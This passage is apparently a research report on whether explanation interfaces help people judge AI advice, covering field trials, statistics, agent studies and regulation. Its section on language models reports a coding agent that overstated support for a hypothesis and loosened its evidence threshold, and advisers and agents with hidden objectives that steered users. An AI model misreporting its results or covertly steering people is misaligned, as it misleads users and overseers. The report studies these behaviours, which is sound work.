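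To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision makers. Allocators who received a surprising recommendation from the simple average made up a story about how it had arisen, decided it was mistaken and overruled it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because people believed they understood the process better than they did. With the machine-learning model, they had nothing to troubleshoot. They also knew that respected peers had helped to develop and test it, an influence the researchers call social proofing.

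The experiment is weak evidence about explanation interfaces, because the algorithms differed in much more than how easy they were to understand. One used five times as many weeks of sales and had the backing of colleagues. An allocator might reasonably distrust a three-week average that ignores an approaching holiday, even if it performs well overall. A cleaner test would use one model, show its reasons for a random half of the recommendations, and tell everyone the same thing about who built it.

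The experiment shows that being able to follow an algorithm's reasoning can lead people to reject its advice for poor reasons. Overruling the recommendations cost money because most of them were worth following, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same habit of troubleshooting would protect a company from a bad recommendation.

### Explanations at an employment service

The Portuguese trial came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation, because both groups used the same model. Counsellors at the employment service must judge each newly registered person's risk of remaining involuntarily unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at six job centres saw the model's assessment (low, medium or high) and its numerical risk score. They kept or replaced the assessment, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

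In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) report that technical limitations forced them to randomise six centres instead of individual counsellors. At three centres, 79 counsellors saw the assessment of a person together with the six facts about that person that had contributed most to it, calculated with SHAP. The 77 counsellors at the other three centres did not see these facts.

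*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports that explanations slightly raised counsellors' confidence in their final decisions but had a negligible effect on the quality of those decisions. The results for the fraud analysts were similar.

In later analyses of how cases differed, the 2022 paper identified the seven characteristics, such as age, most closely tied to the counsellors' own final assessments. Explanations that listed at least four of the seven raised confidence by 0.28 points more on the five-point scale than explanations that listed none. Seeing their own beliefs on the screen seems to have reassured counsellors, whether or not those beliefs were right.

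*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) examined the opposite situation, in which the explanation contradicts the counsellor. The model tended to treat a college education as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower its risk assessments for graduates. By December 2021 the researchers knew who had stayed unemployed, so they could check 5,728 cases that the model had rated high risk.

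In these cases, counsellors who saw explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the control group if college education was not on the list, and 13.9 points less accurate if it was. Most of the additional loss in accuracy occurred when counsellors overrode the model. Wan and colleagues think the disputed item drew attention away from other facts that mattered. This finding is compatible with a negligible overall effect, because it covers only high-risk assessments and the largest loss occurred in only some of those.

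The evidence for this loss is weaker than the published significance levels suggest. The researchers randomised only six centres, and there are 20 ways to choose three of them. A two-sided test based on that random choice can't give a p-value below 0.10, however many people register. The reported uncertainty is about as small as it would be if every assessment were independent.

Comparing graduates with other job seekers at the same centres removes any general difference in accuracy between centres, but not differences in how well the centres judge graduates in particular or in how easily graduates find work nearby. Wan and colleagues found the dispute over college education by searching the trial's own data, so another trial needs to confirm it.

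The pandemic affected the results. For people with the same risk score, final assessments in these high-risk cases were about eight points more accurate in the first half of 2020 than in late 2019, probably because more people stayed unemployed and predictions of high risk came true more often. If explanations had been introduced in January 2020, researchers comparing accuracy before and after could have mistaken this improvement for an effect of the explanations.

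Even real outcomes can be misleading in this kind of work. If a counsellor correctly rates someone as high risk and arranges training, and the person then finds a job, the assessment looks wrong in the records. The trial also did not measure whether job seekers were better off, which is what the employment service ultimately wants to know.

### Lending trials with better results

Two more recent field experiments on loans varied the explanation itself and had more encouraging results. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang and colleagues had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together, and varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

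In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, says that showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale made their disagreements with it more selective, but not much more frequent. Evaluators could see when the factors the algorithm highlighted were inconsistent with each other. Overriding it in those cases tended to improve the decision, though excessive disagreement made decisions worse. Together, evaluators and the algorithm turned away fewer qualified borrowers without significantly increasing the number of approved loans that went bad.

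The other experiment, *1 + 1 > 2?*, took place at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had either extensive information or explanations, but not both, did no better than the machine alone. With both, they significantly reduced the default rate. The researchers think the combination prompted evaluators to connect a fact in the explanation with other facts the machine had missed.

This result fits the idea that explanations help people who have something to check them against. But the reported comparisons are with the machine alone. A significant gain in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, so testing the effect of adding explanations requires a direct comparison.

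Trials like these seem to be much rarer in medicine, aviation and public services. The admissions experiment varied the score, and the Peruvian one varied case lists and dates. The nearest example in medicine is the emergency-department study reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, which found no change in diagnoses.

### How many decisions would rule out a rare harm?

Suppose a hospital introduces an explanation interface and finds that nobody has followed a harmful recommendation. How reassuring this is depends on how many wrong recommendations the staff have seen. If they accept each one with probability p, the chance of no acceptances in n wrong recommendations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

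(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if staff see 30 wrong recommendations and none leads to a harmful acceptance, the true rate of harmful acceptance could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 wrong recommendations with no harmful acceptance. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, staff must make about 6,000 decisions to see that many.

| Acceptance rate to rule out | Wrong recommendations needed | Decisions if the AI errs 5% of the time | Decisions if the AI errs 1% of the time |
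|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

A ward that makes 20 such decisions a day would need 300 days to reach 6,000, and these figures are the best case. One harmful acceptance among the 300 raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the hospital discovers only half of the harmful acceptances, finding none is consistent with a rate as high as 2%. If only one wrong recommendation in ten is dangerous, collecting 300 dangerous recommendations takes ten times as many decisions. The formula also treats every decision as independent, but decisions by the same doctor are related, so 300 wrong recommendations shown to three doctors provide less information than 300 shown to a hundred.

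To find out whether the explanation caused a low rate of harmful acceptances, the hospital needs a comparison group, which requires many more decisions. A trial needs about 2,300 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful acceptances from 2% to 1%. If the AI errs 5% of the time, that means about 92,000 decisions in total, or more than 12 years on the same ward.

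Researchers can shorten a trial by pooling data from many hospitals, or by counting every case in which staff accept wrong advice instead of only those that end in injury. They can also plant cases with wrong advice, known as seeded errors. A retailer could return old purchases known to be fraudulent to its analysts' queue with wrong advice attached, and intercept each decision before it affected a customer. This would test analysts amid their usual workload. The organisation would have to tell staff that such cases exist, which may make them more watchful, and the planted errors would have to resemble the ones the AI really makes.

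### What to record

A useful log records the case as it stood when the user saw it, the advice, the explanation and the software version. Without these, nobody can later reconstruct why a decision seemed reasonable. The log should also record whether the user opened the explanation and for how long, what they decided, whether they asked a colleague, and how the case turned out.

How long an explanation stays on screen is a rougher measure of attention than eye tracking, because a doctor may leave it open for three minutes while on the telephone. This measure is most informative when researchers compare wrong advice with right advice, as in the intensive-care simulation.

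Many organisations watch the override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject. It is easy to calculate and very hard to interpret. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each team overrides 60:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice overridden | 45 | 5 |
| Right advice overridden | 15 | 55 |
| Wrong advice followed | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |

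A manager who watches only the override rate would see no difference between Team A and Team B, even though Team B follows nine times as much wrong advice. Real overrides also vary widely in quality. The *Management Science* guide describes an American chain of car-parts shops where letting people adjust the forecasts behind an inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that human interventions in an algorithm's prices can reduce profits, with large differences between good and bad interventions. In Lu's loan experiment, explanations improved the quality of overrides without substantially changing their number.

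Changes in the rate are ambiguous too. After Zara revised its dashboards to give managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had achieved, the managers who had overridden the software most began to follow it more. This improved their decisions only if the recommendations they now accept are better than the prices they would have chosen.

Later outcomes can resolve the ambiguity, but they arrive slowly, and some are never known. The employment researchers collected theirs 18 months after the trial ended. Hospitals may never learn whether the patients they sent home were ill, and lenders don't find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid unless they lend to a random sample of them. When that would be too costly or dangerous, independent experts can review a sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice.

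### Monitoring after release

Once everyone has the explanation interface, there is no comparison group, so an organisation can't tell whether a change in decisions comes from the explanation, the season or a new manager. It can keep a comparison group by continuing to hide explanations in a small random share of cases, provided the trial gave no sign that hiding them puts anyone at greater risk.

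Reviews should also include a random sample of the advice that users accepted. Overrides attract attention because the disagreement is visible, but overreliance occurs only when the user ends up agreeing with the AI. Wan and colleagues recommend auditing people's decisions as well as the algorithm, and tracking people's confidence. At the employment service, such an audit would have to examine graduates separately, since the problem was not visible in the overall averages.

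A monitoring plan needs thresholds, set before release, for withdrawing the explanation or the whole system. It also has to account for updates, because a retrained model makes different mistakes and produces different explanations. The wrong recommendations that staff caught under the old version are therefore weaker evidence about the new one. If the update cuts the AI's error rate from 5% to 1%, staff must make five times as many decisions before the hospital can establish the same bound, and by Dell'Acqua's argument they will be less attentive during that time.

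## How are explanations from language models and agents tested?

Software calculates a feature attribution from a model by a fixed procedure, whereas a language model writes its own explanation the same way it writes its answers. The explanation nearly always reads well, but it may not describe what led to the answer, and the model can write an equally fluent case for a wrong answer. AI agents add a further difficulty because they carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and running code, and make choices along the way that the user never asked about and may not notice.

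### Faithful or useful

An explanation that isn't faithful to the model can still be useful to the reader. If a model adds up an invoice and lists its sums, the reader can check each line, so it makes no difference whether the model reached the total that way. But if a model advises against a loan because of the applicant's postcode and writes that the applicant's income is too low, the loan officer can confirm that the income is low and still not learn that the postcode was the reason. Faithfulness matters most when the reader needs to know why the model chose something, and least when the reader can check the answer from the explanation alone.

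Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's step-by-step reasoning can misstate the factors that determined its answer (cited in Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*). For the same reason, researchers at the AI company Anthropic treat models' written reasoning cautiously when they investigate misbehaviour.

A model's conclusions can also fail to match its own results. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a data analysis and a prompt that favoured finding support for a hypothesis. One agent's estimates barely changed, but it wrote conclusions supporting the hypothesis almost every time. In one run, it relaxed its own threshold for evidence to accept a result with a p-value of 0.10. These conclusions would have misled a manager who read nothing else, and an evaluator would not have found the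 problem by checking the estimates alone.

### Six ways to show the same reasoning

Lim and colleagues tested which format best helps people find mistakes in a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic problems, factual questions that required combining several texts, and logic puzzles, using six prompting methods that lay out the reasoning differently. They kept 27 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats.

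The researchers then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in versions of nine of these problems. This gave them 42 faulty explanations in which they knew where the error was. Fifty adults recruited in university classes each saw one such problem in all six formats, some faulty and some sound. For each version, participants picked the step with the error, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell.

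| Format | Chosen as best overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

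Participants located errors most often and raised false alarms least often when they were given plain step-by-step reasoning. They also rated it easiest to understand, but almost half of them preferred a plan or a series of smaller problems.

Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so these percentages come from at most 50 judgements per format, divided between sound and faulty versions. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% fits 2 mistakes in 26 judgements, and 20.8% fits 5 in 24, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage of plain steps over plans in locating errors is more convincing, because the rates fit 21 successes out of 22 for plain steps and 12 out of 21 for plans. Plain steps were not clearly better than the series of smaller problems on that measure.

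The mismatch between preference and performance is also less general than Lim and colleagues suggest. Only two more people chose plans as best overall than chose plain steps. Participants most often chose plain steps as the format that made errors easiest to detect, and they were right. Their most serious misjudgment was about plans, which they chose more often than any other format as the most reliable and the one that gave them most confidence in a decision. They failed to locate over 40% of the errors planted in plans.

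Other features of the study make it hard to predict what would happen at work. Participants saw the same problem six times and could find an error by comparing versions, whereas a user normally sees one explanation. Each format came from a different prompt, so the explanations also differed in length and wording. Most importantly, the researchers had asked participants to look for errors, and participants did not have to use the answer for anything.

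### Agents with randomly chosen opinions

Researchers can plant an error only where there is a right answer, but many of the decisions experts make have more than one defensible answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make these decisions themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another.

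The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They estimated how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices about the analysis, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

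Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, so these choices could largely determine the recommendation.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to a German news report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions required it to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its recommendation if the data clearly contradicted it.

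This design lets researchers measure influence without knowing which option is better:

effect of the lean = P(analyst chooses A | agent favours A) − P(analyst chooses A | agent favours B)

P is the probability, and A and B are the two options. A coin flip is unrelated to an analyst's training or the merits of an option, so if the agent had no influence, analysts would match its preference about half the time and the effect would be zero. They matched it 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, an effect of 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points.

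| What the agent's lean affected | Effect, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices about the analysis | +72 | below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side the analyst had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect than its leans on the analysis. The analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This exploratory result suggests that the agent influenced the recommendations mainly through the analysis that led up to them.

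The trial measured whether analysts deferred to the agent, not whether deferring did harm. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and may have sensibly saved effort on a choice that seemed close. The danger is that many teams using the same model would lean the same way, and their matching conclusions could look like independent agreement.

The trial also can't isolate the effect of the written arguments, because every agent both favoured an option and argued for it. To measure that effect, some analysts would need to see the preference without the arguments. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered the analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which is a lesser concern.

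Another Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), describes serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. But only 11 analysts worked without AI, and 新智元 reports that they had chosen to do so. They may have differed from the others in skill or motivation, so the trial doesn't establish how much the agent improved the work. An agent could also prevent coding errors while making choices that its users believe they are making themselves.

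### Why users' own accounts are weak evidence

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These accounts may be sincere, since people persuaded by a good argument naturally give it as their reason. But if the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have argued the opposite case, and most of the analysts would probably have adopted that instead. A manager who reads the justifications can't see this and may conclude that an expert weighed the question independently. The agent's arguments could also be true in every detail and still leave out the hidden instruction that made it favour that option.

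Experts can be wrong about what influenced them even without AI. The neuroscience magazine The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations shifted as much as the students', but the students admitted that the listed price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it.

Users may even be satisfied with advice that leaves them worse off. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Participants rated four options for an everyday decision before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. The researchers had designed one option to be best. Two of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and one of these also used established influence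 tactics.

The misaligned advisers raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In emotional decisions, 86.5% called one misaligned adviser helpful, almost the same as for the neutral one (87.2%). An organisation that surveyed only users of a misaligned adviser would see high ratings and have little reason to investigate.

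IT之家 reports that the Anthropic researchers propose two remedies. The agent could present the strongest arguments on both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first may offer only limited protection, since about 60% of analysts who already had a view changed it when the agent disagreed, according to 新智元.

### Showing users what the agent decided

Another approach is to show people the choices that an agent made without consulting them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues tested this at the University of Washington with 48 novice data analysts (*Agentic Path Maps*, 2026). One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Nine defensible ways of analysing the data gave answers ranging from a positive effect to a negative one.

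Participants stated a belief, saw an AI's analysis, and stated their belief again. In one version, they saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. In the other, they saw several analyses side by side, with a grid showing which choices led to each result. All participants did both versions, on different datasets.

When participants saw several analyses, they gave less weight to the extreme results. Their weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards what they are shown, fell by 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41). They also spent 138 seconds longer on the display and reported more mental effort. Part of the benefit was almost inevitable, because people who see only the most extreme result have nothing else to move towards. An agent that usually produced a middling analysis would leave less room for improvement.

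The alternatives still gave people options they rarely came up with themselves. When the researchers asked what participants would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or control variable. However, one participant picked the analysis closest to their existing belief, and two others worried that people could search for a result they wanted.

Showing nine analyses had no clear advantage over showing three, so a short list may be enough. The nine analyses came from human experts, though, and an agent that generated its own alternatives might leave out the important ones. The question had no right answer, so the experiment also can't show that participants' final beliefs were more accurate.

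In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Sidecar, a panel they built at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. It sits beside the main chat and shows an agent's decisions while the agent is still working. A separate model reads the agent's output and lists choices that the user's instructions left open, along with ideas to explore. The user can also discuss the work in the panel without changing what the agent is doing.

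Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or simple web applications, once with Sidecar and once without. They typically waited a little over a minute for each result. They spent 13% of that time on other browser tabs with Sidecar and 35% without it.

| Median rating, out of 7 | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Attention felt fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while waiting | 2.0 | 5.0 |
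| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realised from the panel what kind of game the agent was building and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same participant did not understand what the agent was doing until it had built the interface. Catching a mistake this early also avoids the work of finishing the wrong product.

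Mental demand doubled, partly because participants had to connect each suggestion with the agent's work and some suggestions were too far ahead. Relevance also depended on the user's job. A designer without coding experience wanted to know how the agent had chosen the spacing and fonts, but she saw cards about an algorithm she had deliberately left to it.

The researchers did not score the quality of the videos or applications, so these results are about engagement and don't show whether users made better decisions. The comparison version also had no side chat, so the chat could account for some of the benefit attributed to the list of decisions. Many participants looked at the panel instead of the agent's code, much as explanations drew hospital staff's attention away from the schedule in the scheduling study. If the second model overlooked a bad decision, a user who relied on its list might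 never find it.

### How far students, puzzles and short sessions can stand in for work

Students may be reasonable substitutes for professionals in studies of whether advice sways people. The estate agents were as easily influenced as undergraduates, and IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably protected analysts in the Anthropic trial. But that trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

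Students are much poorer substitutes for experts when a test depends on finding faults in specialised work. In the think-aloud study *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with different levels of data-science expertise used the same agent on a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less. A study of novices would probably underestimate how many errors experts catch and might overestimate how much work experts would delegate.

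AI judges are not a safe substitute either. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026), judges built on three models consistently preferred analyses that followed a structured method, while the four human domain experts were split. With so few experts, the study is better evidence that AI judges can differ from experts than of what experts generally prefer.

Researchers can plant an error at a known step in a puzzle and count how many people find it. This helps rule out explanation formats in which people miss even simple errors. But a puzzle states everything needed to solve it, while a faulty assumption in an agent's analysis may look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the business. If people can find a wrong sum in a puzzle, that is therefore only weak evidence that they would notice an agent measuring the wrong thing.

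Short sessions also end before users form habits. Five Sidecar participants mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement, so they might read the panel less once it became familiar.

An organisation can test explanations under more realistic conditions by using its own completed projects. It could plant consequential errors in an agent's work and show its usual reviewers the result alone, with the agent's rationale, or with a list of the agent's decisions. For choices with no right answer, it could randomise which option the agent favours and vary whether the agent gives arguments.

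## What do laws and standards require an explanation interface to show?

None of the main rules in the European Union or the United States explicitly requires a company to show that its explanations improve users' decisions. US regulators come closest by expecting usability testing for many medical devices, but that testing isn't specific to explanations.

| Rule | Who receives the information | Must anyone show better decisions? | Status in December 2026 |
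|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | No | Applies from 2027 or 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | Not explicitly | Applies from 2027 or 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | No | Unclear |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Health professionals | No | In force |
| US human-factors validation | Users of a medical device | They must perform critical tasks safely, but no comparison is needed | In use |
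| European aviation guidance | Crews, controllers and engineers | Not explicitly | Not yet binding |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its main explanation duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. The law explicitly excludes financial fraud detection from the credit category, so a tool like the retailer's fraud score would probably not be subject to these duties.

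The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the amendments were in force by 29 July. According to another law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, lists other provisions that took effect on 2 December 2026, which cover new prohibitions and AI-generated content.

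Under Article 13, the company that develops a system (the provider) must design it so that the organisation using it (the deployer) can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. That qualifier seems to allow a system with no explanation interface, if deployers can interpret the output some other way. The instructions also go to the deployer as an organisation, so a bank could receive excellent ones that its loan officers never read.

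Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. A provider could try to meet the duty with an on-screen warning, but a doctor could read the warning, believe it and still accept a dangerous dose the system recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the duty falls mainly on providers, although the bias depends partly on the setting in which people use the system, which the deployer controls.

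A regulator could read Articles 14 and 9 together more strictly and ask for evidence that overseers catch errors. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and Article 9 requires providers to test that high-risk systems comply with the Act, using metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. But the Act specifies no error rate or comparison group, and providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

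Technical standards could supply the missing test. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to draw on research about how people actually use AI. The international document *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO/IEC, 2025) already describes methods for meeting the explainability goals of users, policymakers and others. This guidance helps developers choose a method, but it doesn't set a minimum result for users' decisions.

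### Explanations for the people affected

Article 86 gives people such as rejected loan applicants the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most stand-alone high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

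This explanation arrives after the decision, so it can't help the loan officer decide. An applicant wants to know whether to appeal, correct a mistake in the records or apply again later, while the officer needs to know whether the AI is wrong about this applicant. "Your income is too low for this loan" may help the applicant but give the officer no reason to doubt or trust the recommendation.

It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. The Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk.

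People affected by fully automated decisions already have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The company that ran the check had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and a mathematical formula alone was not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It did not require companies to test whether recipients understand the explanations.

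### How an explanation can keep medical software unregulated

In the United States, an explanation can help a company avoid regulation altogether. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces those rules, sets out its interpretation in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Software must meet four criteria to be exempt:

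- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings
- it displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and treatment guidelines
- it supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing it
- its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

For the last of these, the FDA recommends telling the professional what the software is for, which inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated it. This information can appear in the "software or labeling", so a manual may be enough. Only one recommendation concerns the output itself, which should show relevant facts about the patient and flag problems such as missing data. The FDA adds that professionals will find it helpful to see how the software applied its logic to the patient,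 and that developers should avoid overloading them with information.

In "some cases", developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether they meet this criterion. The law refers to what the software is intended to enable, so a product could qualify even if few doctors ever reviewed the basis for its advice. The guidance isn't binding, and companies generally decide for themselves whether their software is exempt.

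The guidance is much stricter about urgent decisions. The FDA doesn't accept that professionals can review a recommendation independently if they are unlikely to have time. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) write that the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same software predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, it is a regulated device, as is software that raises an alarm for sepsis. An AI that recommended vasopressor doses every hour would almost certainly be regulated too, however well it explained them.

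The FDA bases this exclusion on automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people are in a hurry. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, criticises the agency for supporting the idea with a single paper from 2004. Newer evidence suggests that the concern is justified but that time pressure is only part of the problem. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model misled clinicians even though they were answering a survey, with no patient waiting.

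The exemption also fits poorly with the evidence on when explanations help. The best results in medicine come from marks on images, such as the heatmaps that helped radiologists find lung lesions, but software that analyses images can't be exempt whatever it explains. The exemption mostly covers software that works from records and guidelines. It is easy to defend when the software matches a patient to a published guideline, because a doctor can check the rule, but harder when the software produces a statistical risk score, because a doctor may be able to read every input and still be unable to tell whether the score is right.

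### Watching users perform critical tasks

Medical devices that could cause serious harm if people misuse them usually need human-factors validation, a test of whether users can operate the device safely. The FDA describes it in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm. Representative users then perform those tasks with the final design, in realistic simulated conditions and without coaching. Observers record mistakes, near misses and difficulties, then ask the users what went wrong. The manufacturer must trace serious problems to their causes and either fix the design or justify the remaining risk.

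For an AI that recommends drug doses, noticing and stopping an unsafe dose would be an obvious critical task. The manufacturer would have to insert unsafe doses into the test recommendations and watch what doctors did, much as the Imperial College researchers did in their intensive-care simulation. A high satisfaction score would not make up for doctors failing this task.

The method provides limited evidence about explanations. The FDA recommends testing at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, which is enough to reveal many design faults but not to measure a rare failure. If all 15 stop an unsafe dose, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper 95% bound). The test doesn't require a comparison group without explanations, and without one it can't show whether the explanation helped. The manufacturer also lists the critical tasks. If the list includes entering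 the patient's weight and finding the recommendation, but not rejecting a bad one, users could pass without ever seeing wrong advice.

Testing whether doctors review the software's advice still provides far better evidence than a description of the algorithm. But a company whose software qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to run this test. Its stated intention that doctors can review the advice is accepted instead.

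### Explanations in the cockpit and control room

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written more specifically about explanations for end users, who include flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, separates the information that developers and accident investigators need from "operational explainability", which means giving end users understandable information on how the system reached its results.

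The need for explanations depends on what the AI does. EASA expects no special explanations from a display that helps pilots see nearby traffic, because it hardly changes how they work and existing design rules cover it. EASA does expect them from an assistant that recommends where to divert a flight, so that pilots can use its output to make a decision.

EASA argues that explainability has to be broken down before anyone can assess it, and proposes five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Displaying an explanation is not enough to meet these. For instance, a correct explanation that appears after the pilot has to act would fail on timeliness. But an explanation could have all five attributes and still not improve decisions. EASA wants explanations mainly because users who don't know the logic behind automatic decisions may interact with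 the system less efficiently and lose trust in it, though it recognises that a useful explanation can also lower trust, for example by warning of a malfunction.

Aviation regulators already have a reason to look at crew behaviour, because the rules for large aeroplanes require manufacturers to design the flight deck to prevent crew errors and help crews manage the ones that happen. The concept paper also asks applicants to record enough data to reconstruct what the AI did and how the user interacted with it. An airline could search these records for cases where crews followed bad advice, instead of waiting for an accident.

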